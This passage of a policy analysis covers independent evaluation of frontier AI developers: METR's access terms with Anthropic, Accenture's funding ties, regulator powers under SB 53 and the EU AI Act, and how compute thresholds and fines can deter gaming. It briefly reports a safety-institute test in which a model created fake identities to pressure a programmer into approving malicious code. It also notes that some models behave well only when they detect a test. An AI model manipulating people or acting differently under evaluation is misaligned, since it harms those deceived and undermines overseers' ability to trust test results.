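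Anthropic says that architectural details might leak because evaluators also work with its competitors, and that such details usually have little to do with risk. These seem fair reasons to withhold the details from a risk assessment, but withholding them would make a compute count harder to check. The standard formula requires the number of active parameters, which probably counts as architecture. Without it, an evaluator would have to work from chip-hours and utilisation. Anthropic says it can share architectural information with explicit internal approval when the information is highly relevant.

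METR's publication terms changed several times during 2026. In September, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could edit the summary, but METR signed off on the final text. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions.

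| METR's work for the public | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 summary, September 1 | Could review and edit it |
| Misalignment review, October 20 | Could veto it or redact any part |
| Research speed assessment, November 5 | Could redact any non-public information |
| Embedded team, terms announced October 15 | Can redact information in agreed categories, but can't block publication |

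The embedded terms are clearly the best of these for the public. Evaluators can also publish whether they think a redaction was justified. But Anthropic has the final say on whether information falls into one of the agreed categories, so much depends on how broad those categories are.

METR is the only organization with this level of access. Anthropic divides its evaluators into three tiers, and the other evaluators are still at an early stage, with less information and weaker rights to publish. One is SecureBio, a biosecurity group that is reviewing the chemical and biological part of the August risk report. For a trial review of the previous report, SecureBio received the unredacted text and another 110 pages, and Anthropic answered more than 70 of its questions over two months. Anthropic is also talking to Hugging Face.

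Accenture, the consulting firm, has a different financial relationship with Anthropic. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, even though Anthropic says in the same announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or a government. Neither source of funding exists yet. Accenture also has the largest Claude Code deployment of any Anthropic customer, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

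Anthropic's definition of independence requires an evaluator to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it could probably survive losing the contract, but the team that does the work might not.

Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, so each company can write its own. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes federal-style rules for the whole industry, with testing, auditing and embedded evaluators among their five principles.

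 If legislators adopted them, a company could no longer end an evaluation by declining to renew a contract.

### What California and the EU can check

The Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53 starts from the dilemma that legislators may lock in bad rules if they act before they understand AI's risks, but harm may come first if they wait. The Ziosi report argues that "trust but verify" eases this dilemma because companies have to disclose evidence about their precautions, which officials can use to write better laws later. The report acknowledges that California still needs to strengthen its supply of people who can verify that evidence.

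SB 53 gives officials fairly modest tools for that. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. Their public reports on new models must say how far they involved third-party evaluators, meaning outside bodies that test a model or check a developer's figures, but the act doesn't require them to involve any. It also gives no agency a right to test a model or inspect a data center. The Attorney General can subpoena records under other state laws, as happened with OpenAI, but usually only after there is already some suspicion.

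The act has a sensible rule on redactions. A developer may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents it must publish, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years. The rule resembles the right that METR negotiated by contract, but it is more useful because an investigator can later ask for the original.

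The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers, which it has been able to use since August 2, 2026. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If those aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself. It can require access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A panel of scientists can prompt such an investigation with a formal alert to the office. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information.

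The AI Office can demand the kind of evidence that Anthropic voluntarily showed METR. The public may not see it, because the act also requires officials to protect trade secrets, but a body with legal authority can check the conclusion. It is unclear whether the office has enough skilled people to do so.

### Four arrangements compared

A legislature that wants outside checks can choose among several arrangements, and can also combine them.

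| Arrangement | Independence | Skill | Access | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator paid by the developer | Weak, because the developer can hire someone else | Can be high | Whatever the developer grants | The contract decides what the public sees |
| Evaluator paid from a pooled fund | Stronger, if the fund also chooses the evaluator | Draws on the same few experts | Still needs a contract or a law | The fund can set one redaction rule for all companies |
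| Licensed auditor | Depends on who pays and who can revoke the license | The license sets a minimum | A law can grant a right to see records | Auditors keep secrets from the public but can report to the regulator |
| Government laboratory | Free of the developer's money, but exposed to ministers | Has to compete with industry salaries | A law can compel it | Officials can read trade secrets and may publish little |

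Gujarat's results bear most directly on the first three rows. Its auditors were already licensed, but licensing did little good while plants chose and paid their own auditors. A pooled fund that let each developer pick its evaluator would solve only half of the problem, because an evaluator paid by the fund would still have to please the developer to get its next assignment.

Cost is unlikely to prevent a pool. METR's assessment took a little over half a person-year. Two assessments of that size each year at six companies would take six to seven person-years and cost less than $7 million, even at a generous $1 million per person-year. Anthropic alone expects to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on its work with Accenture. Permanent embedded teams would cost more, but still very little by the industry's standards. It may be harder to get companies to accept an evaluator they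 didn't choose and to share their secrets with it.

METR doesn't fit neatly into any row. It takes no fee from Anthropic, so it doesn't have the incentive that corrupted Gujarat's audits. But Anthropic invited METR in and controls what it sees. Bot Mutiny reports METR's own statement that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. Because METR's reputation depends on that access, the risk of losing it could influence METR more than a fee would.

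A government laboratory avoids that pressure if the law guarantees access. It must be protected from ministers, as good statistical offices are, and it can also make mistakes. Bot Mutiny mentions a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real programmer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

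These arrangements would probably work better together than separately. Licensed evaluators, paid from a pool and assigned by a public body, could do most of the work. A government laboratory could repeat a sample of their tests without warning. This would reproduce most of the Gujarat package, the version supported by evidence.

### Too few evaluators, and too close

Any of these arrangements would draw on a small group of people who mostly know one another. METR's home page lists past risk assessment work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR also partners with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. If METR overlooked some kind of risk, the companies and the regulators might well overlook it too.

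People also move between the companies and the bodies that watch them. During the Anthropic assessment, METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with the company, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. One of the Ziosi report's writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the report is now at OpenAI. A person who hopes to work for a company has a reason to avoid displeasing it, though none of this shows that anyone slanted a conclusion.

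In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority the company can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside.

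METR's published work is the best reply to the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a staff survey that proved very little. According to 春夏冬, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed in October that the risk from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than the company's safeguards. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to write either assessment. But the assessments can't show what METR might have said if it had nothing to lose, and nobody outside the two organizations could know.

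In the Gujarat experiment, the same audit firms became much more truthful when the terms of their work changed. This is evidence against the view of some psychologists, cited by Duflo and colleagues, that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If the result holds for AI, a regulator can get honest work from people with industry ties by changing who assigns and pays them and by repeating their tests. The experiment didn't test the influence of friendship, which may be harder to overcome than that of a fee.

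Excluding everyone with industry connections would rule out people who have worked on frontier models. Some models behave well only when they detect a test, and an inspector without that experience might miss this. A long ban on joining a developer afterward would also discourage good people from becoming inspectors. Shorter bans, public disclosure of conflicts of interest and a second reviewer seem like a reasonable compromise while the field is this small.

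Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests would also ease the shortage of expertise, because running a well-documented test takes less skill than designing one. A university team could rerun such a test without working inside Anthropic or being invited to the next assessment.

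Gyges's complaint about authority is the hardest to answer under present arrangements. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside the largest banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. Anthropic let METR in voluntarily, and no US law would stop it from ending METR's access.

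## Designing thresholds and penalties that discourage gaming

Developers would hide less from evaluators if the law gave them less reason to, and much of that reason comes from how the threshold is designed. Under California's SB 53, a developer that expects to finish slightly above 10^26 operations can avoid the whole cost of compliance by cutting the training run by a few percent, or by underreporting the total by that much.

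### French companies with 49 employees

France has a similarly sharp threshold for employers. A company that reaches 50 employees must, among other things, set up a works council (an elected staff body with its own budget), a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates the cost of these duties using tax data for 1995 to 2007, which cover about 2.2 million companies a year. Its main results come from the roughly 200,000 manufacturers among them.

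Company sizes normally follow a power law, which means that each doubling in size cuts the number of companies by about the same proportion. In France, more companies than expected have 46 to 49 employees, just below the threshold, and fewer than expected have slightly more than 50. Among larger companies the usual pattern returns, but at a lower level. A one-off cost of crossing the threshold would not explain that lasting drop, so Garicano and colleagues infer that the duties work mainly like a tax on every worker, which they estimate at 2.3 percent of labor costs.

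A threshold at 50 employees can make the fiftieth very expensive to hire. If each employee costs 40,000 euros a year, a company with 49 employees would pay 40,000 euros for one more and another 46,000 in extra costs across all 50.

The cost to the whole economy is much less certain. Garicano and colleagues estimate it at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. Gourio and Roys (2012) studied the same threshold in *Size‐dependent regulations, firm size distribution, and reallocation* and found that removing the rules would raise output per worker by just under 0.3 percent.

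Many of the companies that reported 49 employees may have had more. Employers supply the headcounts in the tax data. In *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) recalculated the headcounts from individual workers' social security records, which are much harder to falsify, and the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of companies declaring fewer workers than the records showed rose from about 50 percent to 70 percent near the threshold. Companies with 50 employees were unusually likely to leave out exactly one, and companies with 51 to leave out exactly two. Traces of this pattern appeared even in companies more than 20 employees above the threshold.

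Under-reporting also seems to have helped companies avoid the duty to have a works council. The chance that a company had one jumped from about 25 to 60 percent when its declared size reached 50. It did not jump when the company's size reached 50 in the rebuilt figures, even though those figures are much closer to the measure the law uses.

The headcount a company declares generally doesn't affect its taxes, so tax inspectors have little reason to check it, and a false figure usually carries no penalty. A local tax introduced in 2010 does use a headcount, with a fine of 200 euros for each worker left out. At that rate, a company with 55 employees that declared 49 would owe 1,200 euros, while complying with the 50-employee rules would cost it tens of thousands.

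Researchers haven't settled whether some companies also stopped hiring. Garicano and colleagues also checked payroll data and still found a drop at 50 employees, though a less clear one. The answer matters for AI because the remedies differ. If developers train smaller models to avoid a threshold, the law has changed what they build, for better or worse, but if they only report smaller totals, the regulator needs a second source for the number.

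### What clustering would look like in AI

If developers were avoiding the American threshold, a chart of training compute would show an unusual number of models just below 10^26 operations and a gap just above. Far too few models exist to test this the way economists did in France.

Suppose 30 models fall within a tenfold range around the threshold, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. By chance, about 1.4 of them should land between 9 × 10^25 and 10^26. Three or more would land there about 16 percent of the time, and five or more about 1 percent of the time, so finding three would be weak evidence of gaming and finding five would be much stronger.

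Even that calculation assumes accurate totals. Garicano and colleagues show that the French cluster would be almost impossible to see if headcounts were typically off by about 50 percent. Outside estimates of AI training compute can be off by more than that, as the fourfold revision to one estimate for Anthropic's models showed. Developers below the threshold also don't have to publish their totals, so the test is most likely to lack data on the models that matter most to it.

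A regulator could learn more by comparing each declared total with one rebuilt from other records, as Askenazy and colleagues did. This can expose a single company without comparing it to many others.

### Making the edge less sharp

A legislature can reduce the reward for staying below a threshold by phasing duties in. Suppose full compliance costs a developer $20 million a year. If all the duties start at 10^26 operations, a developer can save $20 million a year by staying just below that threshold. If a quarter of the cost starts at each of 10^25, 3 × 10^25, 10^26 and 3 × 10^26, staying just below any one of them saves only $5 million. The lowest step could be a simple duty to report the total, which would give the regulator the missing figures. However, phasing creates four thresholds for developers to cluster below and four to argue about. California's two tiers don't reduce the reward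 for staying below a compute threshold because they are separated by revenue.

The EU makes its threshold less decisive by treating it only as a presumption and letting the Commission designate models below it. If a developer thinks it has a 30 percent chance of designation even below the threshold, staying below is worth only 70 percent of the compliance cost, or $14 million in the example. A developer with a harmless model above the threshold can also argue openly for an exemption instead of looking for a lower total.

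Designation is a weak deterrent if developers don't expect it. Unlike a threshold, which applies automatically, designation requires the Commission to notice a model that nobody had to report, gather evidence about it and defend the decision. This takes skilled staff and some willingness to upset a company.

### Joining metrics with "or" and "and"

A law can also use more than one metric. A developer trying to avoid a legal duty has to distort more metrics if any one of them can trigger the duty than if all of them must cross their thresholds.

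| A developer has duties if it is above the threshold for | To escape, it must get below the threshold for |
|---|---|
| Compute | Compute |
| Compute or a capability index | Both |
| Compute and revenue | Either one |
| Compute and either AI revenue or research spending | Compute, or both of the money figures |
| Revenue and either compute or a capability index | Revenue, or both of the technical figures |

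Joining two metrics with "or" makes a law harder to escape than joining them with "and", but it also catches more harmless models by mistake. If each metric misses 10 percent of dangerous models, and the errors are independent, an "or" rule misses 1 percent and an "and" rule misses 19 percent. If each metric also catches 10 percent of harmless models, again independently, the "or" rule catches 19 percent of them and the "and" rule catches 1 percent.

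Triggering a duty when either of two metrics crosses its threshold helps only if a developer can't distort both with a single trick. Compute and training cost are a poor pair because leaving a month of training out of the records lowers both. A capability index complements compute fairly well, since that omission doesn't lower a test score.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025). As computing got cheaper, an equally large and capable model could have fallen below the cost threshold and outside the law.

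### Company-size tests

Revenue is probably the hardest of these figures to understate, because a company that reported low revenue to avoid an AI law would normally have to show investors the same figure. The venture capital firm a16z favors revenue-based thresholds as a way to help startups compete, but it invests in the kind of company they would exempt.

How a threshold defines revenue matters a good deal. California counts all the revenue of a company and its affiliates. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would count only "AI-derived revenue", which is easy to identify at a company that sells only access to models. But at a search company that puts AI answers above its advertisements, accountants would have to decide how much of the advertising income comes from AI, and several answers would be defensible.

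A revenue test also exempts a well-funded laboratory that hasn't started selling anything. Anthropic's proposal would therefore also cover developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. But a company's size doesn't measure how dangerous its models are. A company with $100 million in revenue could train a model that helps people make a pathogen, and a law with a size test would exempt the company.

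### When a metric stops tracking its purpose

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on the Institute for Law & AI's website, calls a rule misspecified when it "relies unsuccessfully on proxy terms or metrics". Such a rule can be underinclusive, missing things it should cover, or overinclusive, covering things it shouldn't. For example, Nevada passed a law on driverless cars in 2011 whose definition also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, so the legislature had to replace it.

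The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 is an example of an underinclusive law. It required royalties on digital recording equipment but excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. When the music industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court found that the act didn't apply, because the player copied files from a computer. The judges acknowledged that this reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act", but they thought the text required it.

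The closest precedent for compute thresholds is US controls on supercomputer exports. In 1991, the rules covered any machine that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, so the government raised the threshold six times, to 85 billion by the end of 2000. By then, buyers could link many cheap computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so no threshold for a single machine would have helped, but the government kept using the metric until 2006.

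No single AI threshold can solve two problems that call for opposite changes. More companies cross any fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper, which is a reason to raise it, but models below the threshold also become more capable as training gets more efficient, which is a reason to lower it.

An early draft of SB 1047 covered any model expected to perform at least as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, so that the threshold would adjust automatically as training became more efficient. But a developer would have had to predict its model's performance and compare it with that of a hypothetical 2024 model, which leaves far more room for argument than counting operations.

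### Anti-avoidance clauses

Legislators can try to write laws that cover the likely evasions. Pistillo and Villalobos describe several techniques that let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute, and propose that regulators count some of the compute saved. If regulators decided that a technique had halved the compute needed, a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations would count as 1.2 × 10^26. But the estimates are rough. For one technique, the top of the range they suggest is nearly four times the bottom. A developer near the threshold would have a strong reason to dispute the estimate, and the law would lose some of the simplicity that made compute an attractive metric.

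A broader clause could cover any model whose developer arranged the training mainly to stay below the threshold, including by methods nobody had thought of when the law passed. But it would require evidence of the developer's motives, and a company can usually find an engineering reason for training a slightly smaller model. The clause might still be useful when a company's emails show that its real reason was to avoid the threshold.

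*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends stating a law's purpose in its text, so that judges can rely on it when the literal wording would produce an absurd result, but notes that there is little evidence about how well such clauses work.

A regulator that can amend its rules quickly may not need a perfect clause. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the new versions there. The department banned those too in October 2023 and waived the usual 30-day wait before the rule took effect. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if companies redesigned a chip around the new limit, she would control it "the very next day", although the first correction had taken a year.

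### Who moves the threshold

A scheduled review by a named body makes it harder to leave an obsolete threshold in place. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold but has no fixed date for doing so. California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes. Anthropic's framework proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least annually, with legal limits on its discretion. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set new thresholds from 2027.

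A body with the power to move a threshold will attract lobbying from companies just above it. Publishing the evidence for each change would help, as would applying changes only to training runs that start after the announcement. Otherwise, a developer could be months into an exempt run when a change makes it subject to the legal duties.

Another option is to tie the threshold to the largest training run to date, so that nobody has to update it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives a median forecast of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 if the law covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run. Regulators could plan their staffing around such a steady number. But developers would have to know the size of a competitor's largest run, which is usually secret. One company's enormous run could also exempt everyone else. If the record were 2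 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10^26, too high to cover efficient models at the frontier.

Kumar and Manning expected the number of models above fixed thresholds to grow quickly. When they published in April 2025, about 30 public models exceeded 10^25 operations and two exceeded 10^26. They forecast that by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 (median 165) and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26 (median 81). Both ranges are 90 percent intervals. The forecast assumes that total AI computing grows about fourfold a year and that developers divide their training compute between large and small models roughly as they did from 2017 to 2023.

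It also relies on outside estimates of past models' compute. Anthropic's later disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations makes the forecast for that threshold look too high, at least if other companies have had similar gains in efficiency. The disclosure matters less for the 10^25 forecast, because a model that takes 5 × 10^25 operations still exceeds that threshold.

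### The dispute over 10^25

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that federal rules cover developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and have either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual research spending. By October, a bill Anthropic had drafted was circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the Trump administration on AI, wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

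Sacks returned to the subject on November 30. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports the argument that the threshold is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations used for leading models, so rules meant for the frontier would also cover developers of much weaker models. Large companies could absorb the cost more easily, and this would strengthen their position.

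Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already answered a similar charge in August. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies while "advantaging" smaller competitors, and that many of the regulations the company has supported exempt companies with revenue below a certain level.

The published framework supports Amodei on this point. It applies only to companies that meet both the compute test and the size test, so a startup with $50 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending would be exempt however large its models were. Sacks was criticizing a draft bill, which may have differed from the framework. The objection is stronger for companies just above the size test. Compliance costs of $20 million a year, for example, would be 3.3 percent of revenue for a company with $600 million in revenue and 0.2 percent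 for one with $10 billion.

Some evidence from France suggests that size-based rules do not always favor the largest companies. Garicano and colleagues found that the 50-employee rules hurt workers and large firms but helped small firms, which escaped the duties and paid lower wages. However, this finding covers gains only to exempt small firms, and it comes from an economic model of the labor market.

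Four days after Sacks repeated the objection, Anthropic's disclosure weakened the comparison with 10^27. If some frontier models use fewer than 10^26 operations, they exceed a threshold of 10^25 by less than a factor of ten.

Safety advocates, on the other side of the debate, objected that the October draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

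### When misreporting pays

However well a legislature chooses the threshold, a developer may still report a false number. If it cares only about money, misreporting pays when

G > p × F

where G is what it gains, p is the chance that someone catches it, and F is the fine. Suppose a developer saves $20 million by reporting a total below the threshold. A fine of $1 million can't deter it, even if detection is certain. If the fine is 3 percent of $10 billion in revenue, or $300 million, misreporting stops paying once the chance of detection exceeds 20/300, or 6.7 percent.

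Those two fines are close to the maximums in actual laws. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only against large frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a general-purpose model developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

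| Fine | Amount | Detection needed to deter a $20 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| California's maximum for one violation | $1 million | Cannot deter |
| New York's maximum for a later violation | $3 million | Cannot deter |
| 3 percent of $600 million in revenue | $18 million | Cannot deter |
| A tenth of the 3 percent maximum on $10 billion | $30 million | More than 67 percent |
| 3 percent of $10 billion in revenue | $300 million | More than 6.7 percent |

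California's total could be higher than the figure in the table, because a company that wrongly stayed outside the law would break several rules at once. If a court counted a missing framework, a missing model report and four missing quarterly summaries as six violations, the maximum would be $6 million, which is still less than a third of the gain.

Maximum fines can also overstate the penalty a developer expects. When the EU fined Spain for false deficit figures, the fine was under 1 percent of the legal limit. A developer that expects similar leniency will plan for a fine far below the $300 million maximum.

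A law could also make the company pay back what it saved. The company would then keep the $20 million only if it wasn't caught, so misreporting would pay when (1 − p) × G > p × F. With a $300 million fine, repayment lowers the detection rate needed for deterrence only slightly, from 6.7 to 6.25 percent. With a $1 million fine, repayment makes deterrence possible, but only if the regulator catches more than 95 percent of false reports.

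Losing access to the market may frighten a company more than any of these fines, as Cruise found when California suspended its permits. Anthropic's framework includes the option of barring a developer from releasing more models until it corrects a violation. For a model expected to earn $3 billion a year, each month of delay would cost about $250 million in revenue.

U.S. rules on false statements leave a gap because California's may not cover a company's report of its total training compute. Anthropic's proposal would ban false statements in required disclosures, with penalties that increase with repeated violations and global revenue, but it doesn't list training compute among those disclosures. Legislators could close the gap by requiring every company with enough chips to reach the threshold to sign a statement of its total training compute.

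The EU's rule is broader. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information. Failing to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold is a separate violation with the same maximum fine.

Very large fines can also discourage companies from correcting honest mistakes, so the law could greatly reduce the fine for a company that corrects its own figures before an inspector arrives.

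### Rules that learn and rules that stay put

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue that the search for a durable metric is a mistake, because any metric becomes unreliable under enough pressure, as Goodhart's law predicts. They think replacing a failing benchmark with a harder one only delays the problem. They want institutions whose main job is to check whether metrics still measure what they were meant to, and to learn from how metrics fail.

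They propose using several metrics that constrain one another, rather than a single combined score, along with periodic independent reviews and evaluators with different incentives. Every major evaluation framework would also have a sunset clause and would expire unless someone showed that it still worked. Warning signs would include scores that suddenly approach the maximum, top models that become hard to tell apart, and benchmark gains that don't appear in real use. By those standards, SWE-bench Verified would have been due for retirement well before OpenAI stopped using it.

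The argument is convincing for benchmarks, but legal duties also have to be predictable. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* borrows an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. A speed limit of 55 is easier to follow and enforce than an order to "drive safely", even though some people drive safely at 60 and dangerously at 50. A developer planning a months-long training run needs to know which duties will apply when it ends. Vague or constantly changing rules also give officials more power to favor one company over another.

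The same article notes that agencies often treat reviews as a formality. A sunset clause that applies to the duty, and not just the metric, is even riskier, because a divided legislature could let the whole law lapse by doing nothing.

Gasser and colleagues mention a practice that could satisfy both sides. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on medical devices that use AI calls for an advance plan for how a device will change and how its maker will test the changes. An AI law could include a similar plan for its thresholds. The plan could name the body that reviews them, the review date, the evidence that body must consider and the most it can move a threshold in one year. It could also keep the old metric in force until a new one replaces it. Developers would then know the range of next year's threshold, though not its exact value. The cap on each change would also slow the regulator's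 response if AI capabilities suddenly jumped, so the law would still need something like the EU's power to designate individual models.
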